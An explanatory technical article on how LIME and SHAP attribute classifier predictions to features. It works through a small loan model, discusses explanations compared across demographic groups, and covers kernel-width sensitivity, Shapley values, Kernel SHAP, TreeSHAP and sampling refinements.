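# LIME and SHAP: how they explain classifiers, and whether explanations by demographic group help oversight

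## What are LIME and SHAP, and what does a per-group explanation mean?

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. If a bank's model scores a loan application, either method can list facts from the application, such as income, and give each a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to the score. In their general form, neither method needs access to the model's internals. Each feeds the model altered copies of the application, called perturbations, and records how the score changes.

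*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the behaviour of a complicated model near the case being explained. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which takes a game theory rule for dividing a total among the players who produced it and applies it to the inputs of a prediction. Researchers and auditors have since used both methods to study discrimination by comparing explanations between groups such as women and men, though what they compare varies a good deal.

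### Classifiers, scores and a small loan model

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who will not. Its inputs, called features, are the recorded facts about a case. Most classifiers first produce a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that users read as a probability. A decision threshold then turns the score into a decision. For example, a bank might approve every application that scores 0.6 or more and refuse the rest. LIME and SHAP usually explain the score. The bank chooses the threshold separately, and moving it can change who gets a loan without changing anyone's score.

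Suppose the bank uses two features. *I* is 1 for an applicant with high income and 0 otherwise, and *H* is 1 for an applicant with a long credit history and 0 otherwise. The model is

$$\text{score} = 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.1H + 0.2IH$$

Every applicant starts at 0.2. High income adds 0.3, a long history adds 0.1, and having both adds a further 0.2. That extra 0.2 is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the other. A long history therefore adds 0.1 for someone with low income and 0.3 for someone with high income.

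Equal numbers of women and men apply. Half of each group has a high income, independently of credit history, but 25% of the women have a long credit history, compared with 75% of the men.

| Income | Credit history | Score | Share of women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | 0.2 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Low | Long | 0.3 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| High | Short | 0.5 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| High | Long | 0.8 | 12.5% | 37.5% |

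The average score is 0.40 for women and 0.50 for men, although the formula does not include sex. Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. A bank cannot rule out discrimination just by leaving sex out of the model, because other features, called proxies, can indicate an applicant's sex. The name of a women's college on a CV is an obvious proxy. Credit history is a weaker one here, since three out of four applicants with a long history are men. A proxy may also be a good predictor of repayment, which is much of the reason these cases are hard to judge.

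The difference of 0.10 is a demographic parity gap. The term covers a difference between groups in either average score or the rate of favourable decisions, and these two gaps can differ. With the threshold at 0.6, the bank approves only applicants with both advantages, which is 12.5% of women and 37.5% of men. With the threshold at 0.4, it approves everyone with high income and nobody else, which is half of each group, so the gap in decisions is zero while the gap in average scores is still 0.10. Anyone explaining "the gap" in a lending model therefore has to say which one they mean. A gap of either kind calls for an explanation but does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

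### What makes a model a black box

The loan model's formula is short enough to read, so nobody needs LIME or SHAP to understand it. This makes the model useful for checking the two methods, because anyone can compare their explanations with the formula itself. Users of a black-box classifier can't make that comparison, because they either can't see its rule or can't follow it.

Both situations are common in finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, a third of AI applications came from outside suppliers. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of applications. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often several hundred, so the full model is hard to read even though each tree is easy to read. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the technology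 and 34% reported a complete one. According to the survey, the partial understanding was largely due to models bought from other companies.

LIME and SHAP are post hoc methods, which means they explain a model after someone has built it. The alternative is to build a model that people can read, such as a short scoring formula or a small decision tree. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer this where it is feasible, but point out that many modern models have no known readable equivalent. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model, so the two may disagree. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, regardless of whether the model is right. If the model uses a bad rule, a faithful explanation shows that rule.

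Comparisons between groups also depend on the distinction between local explanations, which concern one case, and global explanations, which concern the model's overall behaviour. In the loan model, it is a local fact that a long history adds only 0.1 for a particular low-income applicant, and a global fact that income moves the score more than credit history does on average. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that features that matter globally may not matter in a given case, and vice versa. Both methods are fundamentally local, but people often combine local explanations to get a global picture. This seems to be the normal use in intensive care research. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that reported some explanation method, most often SHAP. These studies usually ranked features across all patients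 rather than explaining any one patient's case in a way a doctor could act on.

### Who uses them, and for what

*From XAI to Stories* (2026) describes LIME and SHAP as the two most widely adopted post hoc methods. Usage figures support this for SHAP, but less consistently for LIME. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of the firms already using AI used some explanation method and 64% used SHAP. Only general rankings of feature importance were more common, at 72%. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review of health studies, counted 22 that applied explanation methods; 21 used SHAP and one used LIME, with a marked rise in 2025. SHAP was less common in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, where 45 of the 61 studies with explanations ranked features by importance, nine used SHAP and one used LIME.

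LIME does better among people who work with text. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts on language software, of whom eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME. ClickHouse's *shap* page shows 7.5 million downloads of the SHAP software in a month and 301 million in total. Automated systems constantly reinstall such packages, so the number of people downloading the software is surely far smaller.

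People choose explanation methods partly for their popularity. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had used post hoc methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, the family that includes LIME and SHAP. When asked why they chose their method, 53% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% cited its popularity, and only 29% cited rigorous research behind it.

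People want different things from explanations. Developers want to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would fail on messages from anywhere else, but its accuracy on the test messages did not show this.

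A decision-maker, such as a doctor or a loan officer, has the narrower problem of whether to act on one prediction about one person. Ribeiro and colleagues imagined a model that predicts a patient has flu, with an explanation that lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu and about the patient. How much this helps depends on what she knows and on how accurately the list reflects what the model used.

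People want to know why a decision went against them, and often what they could do about it. Attributions help more with the first question than the second. An applicant who learns that her short credit history counted against her still does not know whether a longer one would have got her the loan, because that also depends on the threshold. In the loan model with a threshold of 0.6, a long history would be enough if her income is high but not if it is low.

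Auditors want to know whether a model treats people lawfully, and the model's owner may not want them to find out. They need explanations that hold across many cases and remain reliable when somebody has a reason to tamper with them. This use is more demanding than the other three and seems to be uncommon so far. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about intended audiences, 62% of respondents named machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50% experts in other fields, and 29% non-experts. More than half gave understanding patterns in data, building trust or debugging as a goal, while fewer than one in ten mentioned compliance with regulations.

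### Three meanings of "per-group explanation"

An auditor who asks the bank for explanations by sex could receive any of three quite different things.

The bank might explain each application separately and then check whether women's explanations are as good as men's. "Good" could mean fidelity, in which case the difference between the groups is a fidelity gap. It could also mean stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, or repeatability, which is how little it changes when the bank reruns the method on the same input. Any such check tests the explanations, not the lending directly. If the bank gave every applicant the true formula, fidelity would be perfect for both sexes, but the average scores would still be 0.10 apart. A model could also give both groups the same average score while its explanations fitted one group badly. That would harm the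 people who rely on those explanations, but not in the same way as being refused a loan.

Alternatively, the bank might average the attributions within each group. For credit history, it would average the SHAP values for all the women, do the same for the men, and show the two averages side by side. These averages describe the model, specifically how much each feature tends to raise or lower women's and men's scores. SHAP divides the difference between one person's score and an average score among the features. Someone has to choose whose scores go into that average, and the results depend heavily on that choice. A woman's credit history may count against her when she is compared with all applicants but make little difference when she is compared with other women.

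Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, advise against using SHAP to compare individual patients across subgroups, because attributions are not calibrated across patient populations. An average over thousands of people is less erratic than a single value, but averaging does not remove the problem of the starting point. They also caution that a feature with a low average impact can be critical for a particular subgroup, and that a high SHAP value may reflect an unmeasured proxy instead of a direct cause.

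The remaining option is to split the gap itself, a difference of 0.10 in average scores, into amounts for each feature that add up to 0.10. Incomes are alike in the two groups, which suggests that credit history accounts for the gap. But income still affects the gap's size. If every applicant had low income, the averages would differ by 0.05, and if every applicant had high income, they would differ by 0.15, because a long credit history raises the score three times as much for applicants with high income. The data do not determine whether income should therefore be assigned some of the 0.10. That depends on the rule for dividing the gap, and two competent analysts could choose different rules.

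Even an agreed split would show only how the gap arises. Suppose all of it comes from credit history. The bank will reply that people with long histories repay more often, and the auditor will want to see the repayment records to check this. Neither LIME nor SHAP uses those records when it explains a score.

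## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME's surrogate is usually a short linear formula, and the user sees its coefficients as the attributions. The algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues has five steps:

1. Make perturbations of the case, often several thousand.
2. Run the black box on each perturbation and record the score.
3. Weight each perturbation by how closely it resembles the original case.
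4. Fit a linear model to the scores, using only a few features. Errors on heavily weighted perturbations count for more.
5. Report the coefficients of the linear model.

The surrogate and the black box can use different inputs. A text classifier may turn every word into hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. For the surrogate, LIME instead describes each perturbation with a row of ones and zeros. A 1 means that a recognisable piece of the case, such as a word, is unchanged, and a 0 means that it is missing or different. The original case is a row of ones. A word's coefficient in the surrogate estimates how much the word's presence adds to the score.

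### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the search for a surrogate as a minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the case, $f$ is the black box and $G$ is the set of candidate surrogates, usually linear formulas. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a candidate $g$ imitates the black box near $x$, $\pi_x$ defines what counts as near, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The candidate with the lowest total is the explanation, $\xi(x)$. For linear surrogates, the loss and the weights are

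$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{s^2}\right)$$

where $z$ is a perturbation in the form that the black box reads and $z'$ is the same perturbation as ones and zeros. $D$ is a distance. The function $\pi_x$ is the proximity kernel, and $s$ is its width, also called the bandwidth. A perturbation identical to the case has a weight of 1. At a distance of $s$ the weight is 0.37, and at twice that distance it is 0.02.

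The penalty $\Omega$ is zero for a formula with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite for anything longer. Finding the best such formula is impractical with many features, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate it. They select $K$ features with a lasso regression, which pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the coefficients of those features by least squares.

The standard LIME package differs slightly from this. According to its documentation, the package reports up to 10 features by default and fits them by ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients. The shrinkage is negligible with the package's usual number of perturbations.

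### Perturbing tables, text and images

For tables, the package first cuts each numerical column into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data. To make each of its 5,000 perturbations, it draws a range for every numerical column and then a value within that range. For categorical columns, it draws each category as often as it occurs in the training data. It draws each column separately, so any correlation between columns disappears. A numerical feature counts as unchanged if its new value falls in the same range as the original one. LIME's output for tables therefore refers to ranges, such as "income between 42,000 and 60,000".

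*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a catalogue of the properties of explanation methods, notes that cutting the data into ranges before sampling produces perturbations from all over the data, and that the weights then counterbalance this. With the default settings, however, the weights don't make the result very local. In the package's source code, of which *lime tabular* is a published copy, the squared distance is the number of features that changed range, and the kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The code also takes the square root of the kernel, so a perturbation that differs from the case in every feature has a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are.

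The procedure is simpler for text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the package picks a random number of distinct words and deletes every occurrence of them. Each altered message's weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. At the default width of 0.25, the weight is about 0.50 for a message that has lost half its distinct words and about 0.02 for one that has lost nine-tenths. Mardaoui and Garreau find no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

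For images, the pieces are superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, explain that the package has an even chance of leaving each patch as it is or filling it with its average colour. By default it makes 1,000 such pictures. Filling a nearly uniform patch hardly changes it, so its coefficient may be close to zero even if the classifier relies on it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a list of patches also can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because every patch has the sepia tone.

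### An income threshold

Suppose a classifier approves anyone who earns 50,000 or more and refuses everyone else, and an applicant earns 45,000. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, this example leaves out the package's ranges and uses five perturbed incomes, with distance measured in thousands.

| Income | Decision (1 = approve) | Weight if *s* = 5 | Weight if *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
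| 40,000 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 45,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 55,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Let $k$ be the number of 5,000 steps from 45,000, which runs from −2 to 2. The incomes and weights are symmetric around the applicant, so the weighted least-squares slope is the sum of weight × $k$ × decision divided by the sum of weight × $k^2$. With $s = 5$ this is 0.405 / 0.882, or about 0.46 per 5,000 of income. With $s = 10$ it is 1.515 / 4.501, or about 0.34.

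Income has no constant effect on this classifier's decision, so neither number is "the" effect. A raise of 4,000 would change nothing for this applicant, a raise of 5,000 would get her approved, and a larger raise would make no further difference. A straight line has to spread this one jump over a range of incomes, and $s$ sets how wide that range is. The slope approaches 0.5 as $s$ shrinks towards zero and 0.3 as $s$ grows, so the analyst can get any value in between by choosing $s$. The choice of perturbations matters just as much. If the perturbed incomes are 43, 44, 45, 46 and 47 thousand, the classifier refuses every one and the slope is zero for all values of $s$.

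The surrogate is also wrong for the applicant herself. At 45,000 it predicts 0.22 with the narrow kernel and 0.35 with the wide one, when the true output is 0. The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, does not help much in choosing between the kernels. It is the share of the weighted variation that the line accounts for, and it is higher for the wide kernel (0.68) than for the narrow one (0.61), even though the wide kernel is further off for the person whose decision needs explaining.

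With the package's default ranges, the explanation is different. Suppose the quartiles of income are 30,000, 42,000 and 60,000, so that the applicant falls in the range from 42,000 to 60,000, and half of the perturbed incomes in that range are above 50,000. The average decision inside the range is then 0.5. Outside it the average is one third, because the classifier approves everyone in the top range and nobody in the bottom two. Since there is only one feature, LIME's coefficient is the difference between these averages, about +0.17, whatever the kernel width. A refused applicant in this range would read that her income counted in favour of approval. An approved applicant who earns 55,000 would receive the same explanation.

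### What the coefficients settle on

LIME samples at random, so its coefficients vary somewhat from run to run. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants that try to reduce this and other problems. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) works out the values the coefficients approach as the number of perturbations grows, for a slightly simplified version of LIME for tables with normally distributed perturbations and weights based on actual distances. The paper uses a linear black box, $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$, because a method that fails on such a model would be hard to trust on a more complicated one.

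They proved that, with high probability, the coefficient of feature $j$ comes close to

$$\beta_j = -\,a_j\,\frac{\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}$$

In this formula, $a_j$ is the model's own coefficient, the rate at which the score changes with that feature (its partial derivative). The term $\alpha_j$ is the weighted share of perturbations that stay in the case's range, and $\theta_j$ depends on where the edges of that range lie relative to the weighted centre of the perturbations.

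Each LIME coefficient is proportional to the true coefficient $a_j$, and a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. But the factor that multiplies $a_j$ differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight additional unused features. The two active features matter equally, yet their LIME coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. The other eight coefficients were zero apart from sampling noise. They advise against reading too much into the size of a coefficient, which seems right to me for any comparison between features.

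A feature that the model does use can also vanish. The weights pull the centre of the perturbations from the training average towards the case. If that centre lands exactly in the middle of the case's range, $\theta_j$ is zero. Perturbed values above the range then offset those below it, the average score outside the range equals the average inside, and LIME finds no difference to report. This happens at one particular kernel width $\nu$:

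$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\xi_j - m_j}{m_j - \mu_j}$$

where $\xi_j$ is the case's value, $m_j$ is the midpoint of its range, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the training data. Such a width exists only if the midpoint lies between the training mean and the case's value. In the example above, changing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed $x_2$ from the explanation and left $x_1$ in it.

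*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a follow-up that uses the package's default weights, corrects part of this account. With those weights, the kernel width does not affect LIME's coefficients for a linear model, so it cannot reduce a feature's coefficient to zero, though the number of ranges still can. LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's own coefficient multiplied by a difference: the feature's average value in the case's range minus the average of its averages in the other ranges.

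Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000 and a model's score rises by 0.01 for every 1,000. If LIME divides incomes into four equal ranges, an income of 45,000 falls between 25,000 and 50,000, where the average is 37,500. The other three ranges average about 54,200, so the coefficient is −0.17. With five ranges, the same income falls between 40,000 and 60,000. The average there is 50,000, the same as in the other four ranges combined, so the coefficient is zero even though the model and the applicant haven't changed. In an example with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg brought every coefficient close to zero by going from four ranges to five.

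For models that are not linear, the kernel width still matters under the default weights, and changing it can even reverse a coefficient's sign. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested this on a random forest trained on German credit data, which cover 1,000 people and 20 features. When they halved the kernel width, 20% of the LIME coefficients changed sign. An applicant could therefore be told that a fact counted for her or against her depending on the kernel width. Fidelity depends on the same settings, as Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, a study of whether explanations fit some demographic groups worse than others.

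### Reading a coefficient

When the kernel is wide, a LIME coefficient for a table or an image is the average score of the perturbations in which the feature is unchanged, minus the average score of those in which it is different. A narrower kernel gives more weight to perturbations that resemble the case, but the coefficient still compares averages taken while the other features are changing too.

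The loan model from the first section shows how LIME averages over an interaction. An applicant with a high income and a short credit history scores 0.5. If the training data resemble the bank's applicants, the package's default settings give her high income about +0.38 and her short history about −0.22. According to the formula, a low income would have lowered her score by 0.3, and a long history would have raised it by 0.3. LIME's figures differ because high income adds 0.3 with a short history and 0.5 with a long one, and perturbations with a short history carry 61% of the weight. The income coefficient is therefore 0.61 × 0.3 + 0.39 × 0.5, or 0.38. It is a correct average, but it does not measure how much her score would change if only her income changed.

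With stronger interactions, the difference can be much larger. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if every part of a certain shape is lit. If the shape spans four superpixels, LIME gives each a coefficient of about 1/8, although blacking out any one of them would change the output from 1 to 0.

A coefficient of zero is similarly ambiguous. The model may not use the feature, or the feature's effects may have cancelled out across the perturbations. A non-zero coefficient also doesn't prove that the model used the feature in this case. Amoukou and Brunel built a model that switches between two linear formulas, and found that LIME gave a non-zero coefficient to a feature absent from the formula that applied, because LIME's perturbations had crossed into the region where the other formula applies. This is compatible with the proof that unused features get zero, which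 covers only features that the model uses nowhere.

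## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the features?

SHAP takes the difference between an applicant's score and the average score, and divides it exactly among the features using a rule from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. LIME's coefficients have no such fixed total. For the applicant with a high income and a short credit history, they were +0.38 and −0.22, which sum to neither her score of 0.5 nor its difference from the average.

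### Shapley's rule

Shapley considered games in which players can work together in groups, called coalitions. A function $v(S)$ gives the amount that each coalition $S$ can earn without the other players. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967), he explains a player's value by having the players arrive one at a time in random order. The value, now called the Shapley value, is the average change in what the group can earn when that player arrives, taken over all possible orders.

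One of his examples is a market for gloves, where a pair sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. Suppose one trader has a left glove and two traders have a right glove each. The owner of the left glove adds $1 unless she arrives first, so she adds it in four of the six possible orders, and her value is about $0.67. Each owner of a right glove adds $1 only when arriving after her and before the other right-glove owner. That happens in one order out of six, so each has a value of about $0.17. Without either one of them, the group would still earn $1, so a method that removed one player at a time would give them both nothing. Averaging over orders gives some credit to players who can replace each other, and it does the same for features.

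To turn this into a formula, group the orders by which players arrive before player $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S:\; i \notin S} w(S)\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad w(S) = \frac{1}{n\,\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum covers every coalition $S$ that leaves out player $i$. There are $n$ players in all, $|S|$ of them are in $S$, and $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size without $i$. The weight $w(S)$ is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

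This is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to what all the players earn together.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Null player:** a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's values add up too.

Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* lists the three axioms in Shapley's 1953 version. The efficiency axiom also requires that null players receive nothing. Additivity is harder to defend as fair than the other axioms, but it is very convenient for machine learning. For example, a gradient boosting model's Shapley values are the sums of its trees' Shapley values.

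Lundberg and Lee state the result differently. They consider all explanations that are linear formulas in ones and zeros, including LIME's usual surrogates, and show that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution does not fall. They take the payoffs $v(S)$ as given, so their proof does not show what the payoffs should be.

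### Features as players

In SHAP, the players are the features of one case. The payoff of a coalition is the expected output of the model when only the features in that coalition are known:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the case and $f$ is the model. The payoff is the average score, called the baseline, when no features are known, and the model's score for $x$ when all of them are known. Most models can't run with features missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from background data, and how it does this can change the result. In the loan model, the usual methods give the same result because income and credit history are independent across all applicants.

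For example, an applicant with a high income and a long credit history scores 0.80. The background data is all the bank's applicants. Half of them have a high income and half have a long history.

| What is known about her | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| High income | 0.65 |
| Long credit history | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.80 |

For example, an applicant with a high income scores 0.5 with a short history and 0.8 with a long one. Short and long histories are equally common, so the expected score for a high-income applicant is 0.65. The two features can be added in only two orders.

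| Order | Income adds | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Credit history first | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.225 | 0.125 |

The attributions sum to 0.35, which is her score of 0.80 minus the baseline of 0.45.

Because of additivity, each of these attributions is the sum of contributions from the terms of the formula, $0.2 + 0.3I + 0.1H + 0.2IH$. The term $0.3I$ equals 0.30 for her and averages 0.15 across applicants, so it contributes the difference, 0.15, to income's attribution. In the same way, $0.1H$ contributes 0.05 to credit history's. The interaction term equals 0.20 for her but averages only 0.05, since one applicant in four has both a high income and a long history. SHAP splits the difference of 0.15 equally, giving each feature 0.075. The split is equal only because high incomes and long histories are equally common here.

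Someone who sees only the 0.225 cannot tell that a third of it comes from the interaction. Her score would also fall by more than 0.225 if her income became low: it would drop by 0.50, from 0.80 to 0.30. SHAP's figure is smaller partly because it compares her with a mixed population, half of whom also have a high income.

The same calculation for all four kinds of applicant gives:

| Income | Credit history | Score | Income's attribution | Credit history's attribution |
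|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | 0.2 | −0.175 | −0.075 |
| Low | Long | 0.3 | −0.225 | +0.075 |
| High | Short | 0.5 | +0.175 | −0.125 |
| High | Long | 0.8 | +0.225 | +0.125 |

A low income counts more heavily against someone with a long history, because a high income would have been worth more to that person.

### Kernel SHAP and LIME

Two features form four coalitions, and each extra feature doubles the number, so the 20 features in the German credit data form 1,048,576. If the software averages over 100 background cases for each coalition, an exact explanation of one applicant takes about 100 million runs of the model. No known method computes exact explanations quickly for every kind of model.

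Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of coalitions. It fits a linear formula to their payoffs, much as LIME fits one to the scores of its perturbations. The formula is $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$, where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is in the coalition and 0 if it is absent. With $M$ features, the weight on a coalition's squared error is

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

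where $|z'|$ is the number of features in the coalition. If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so the formula has to match the baseline and the score precisely. In practice the software imposes these two conditions as constraints.

For the loan applicant, the constraints are $\phi_0 = 0.45$ and $\phi_I + \phi_H = 0.35$. The two remaining coalitions, income alone and credit history alone, have equal weight. Income alone raises the expected score by 0.20 and credit history alone raises it by 0.10, which leaves 0.05 of the 0.35 unassigned. Splitting this equally between the features minimizes the total squared error, and again gives 0.225 for income and 0.125 for credit history.

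LIME's weights follow a different pattern. With ten features, its default weights for tables compare with Kernel SHAP's as follows:

| Features kept from the original case | Kernel SHAP weight | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | infinite | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.45 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.41 |

With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a coalition of one feature as much weight as a coalition of nine, so it is not local in LIME's sense. Shapley's formula gives every coalition size the same total influence, so a coalition counts for less when many others share its size. There are ten coalitions of one feature and 252 of five.

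LIME also usually limits the number of features in its formula, while the regression that recovers Shapley values does not. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's weights and penalty as heuristic choices and note that the resulting coefficients can violate local accuracy or consistency.

The zeros also have different meanings. In LIME's default version for tables, a zero means that the feature's value has changed, while in Kernel SHAP it means that the value comes from the background data and may be the same as before. For the applicant with a high income and a short history, SHAP gives income +0.175 and LIME gives it +0.38. Much of this difference arises because SHAP replaces her income with a random applicant's, which leaves it unchanged half the time. LIME's surrogate also predicts a score of 0.53 for her, while SHAP's figures reproduce the model's score of 0.50 exactly, although that alone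 doesn't make them the better description of how the model uses her income.

### TreeSHAP

Kernel SHAP works with any model, but its results can vary between runs because it relies on sampling. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019; preprint of a 2020 journal article) describes TreeSHAP, an algorithm that calculates the values exactly for models made of decision trees. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees, so it needs access to the model's internals.

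A decision tree sends each case through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds the output. To find a coalition's payoff, TreeSHAP follows the case's branch wherever the tree splits on a feature in the coalition. At any other split, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Suppose the loan model is a tree that splits on income and then on credit history. If the coalition contains only her long credit history, TreeSHAP takes both income branches at half weight and the long-history branch under each. Those two leaves hold 0.3 and 0.8, so the payoff is 0.55, as before.

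Doing this separately for every coalition would still take exponential time. But many coalitions follow the same route down a tree, so TreeSHAP processes them together. As it descends, it tracks what share of the coalitions of each size reaches each branch, because Shapley's weights depend on coalition size.

With $T$ trees, at most $L$ leaves per tree, $M$ features and a maximum depth of $D$, this reduces the work from the order of $TLM2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves, a depth of six and 20 features, the first expression is about 1.3 trillion and the second about 2.3 million. For a kidney disease model with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to produce attributions with little noise for their dataset. Separate figures for each pair of interacting features would take more than three years.

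The standard algorithm explains the direct output of the trees, which in a gradient boosting classifier is normally the log-odds. The model then converts the log-odds into a probability. The attributions therefore add up to a difference in log-odds, and there is no simple way to convert each one into percentage points.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) speeds up the calculation. It includes each of the other features in the coalition with probability $p$, calculates the average effect of adding the feature, and then averages that effect over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. In the loan example, income adds 0.20 if her credit history is unknown and 0.25 if it is known, so its average effect is $0.20(1-p) + 0.25p$ for a given $p$, and 0.225 over all values of $p$. For a tree, the effect is always a polynomial in $p$, and eight well-chosen values of $p$ were enough to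 calculate the final average to the limits of the computer's precision.

On 12 models built with XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting package, their method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. For the model that took longest to explain, which had 10,000 trees, the time to explain 1,000 cases fell from 51.8 seconds to 5.6. They have merged the code into XGBoost.

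### Better sampling for other models

Models that aren't made of trees still mostly need sampling, and recent research tries to make the estimates more accurate for a given number of coalitions. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how often Kernel SHAP picks coalitions of each size. With ten features, basic Kernel SHAP picks coalitions of one feature about 2.8 times as often as coalitions of five. Their version, Leverage SHAP, picks every size equally often, which matches the coalitions' influence on the regression. They proved that it can get close to the best possible fit with on the order of $n \log n$ coalitions, where $n$ is the number of features.

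They tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets, using tree models so they could compare the estimates with exact values. On the Adult census data, with ten coalitions per feature, the average squared error relative to the size of the true values was 0.060 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.010 for the version in the SHAP package and 0.004 for Leverage SHAP. The square roots of the last two figures give errors of about 10% and 6% of the overall size of the attributions. Across the datasets, Leverage SHAP had roughly half the error of the SHAP package.

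Theorists have since derived guarantees for Kernel SHAP as well. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), a sample on the order of $n \log^4 n$ is enough for Kernel SHAP and $n \log^2 n$ for Leverage SHAP. *Adalina* (2026) finds that, for a given error and a given chance of exceeding it, the number of runs a modified version of Kernel SHAP needs grows only in proportion to $n$. These are upper limits that leave out constant factors, so they are little help in predicting which method will do better on a particular loan model.

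Much of the improvement in practice comes from paired sampling, which the SHAP package already uses. Whenever the software picks a coalition, it also picks the one made up of all the features the first left out. Musco and Witter found that this cut the error by a factor of about four or more across the sample sizes they tested. *PolySHAP* (2026), which adds interaction terms to the regression, proves that pairing has the same effect as adding a term for every pair of features.

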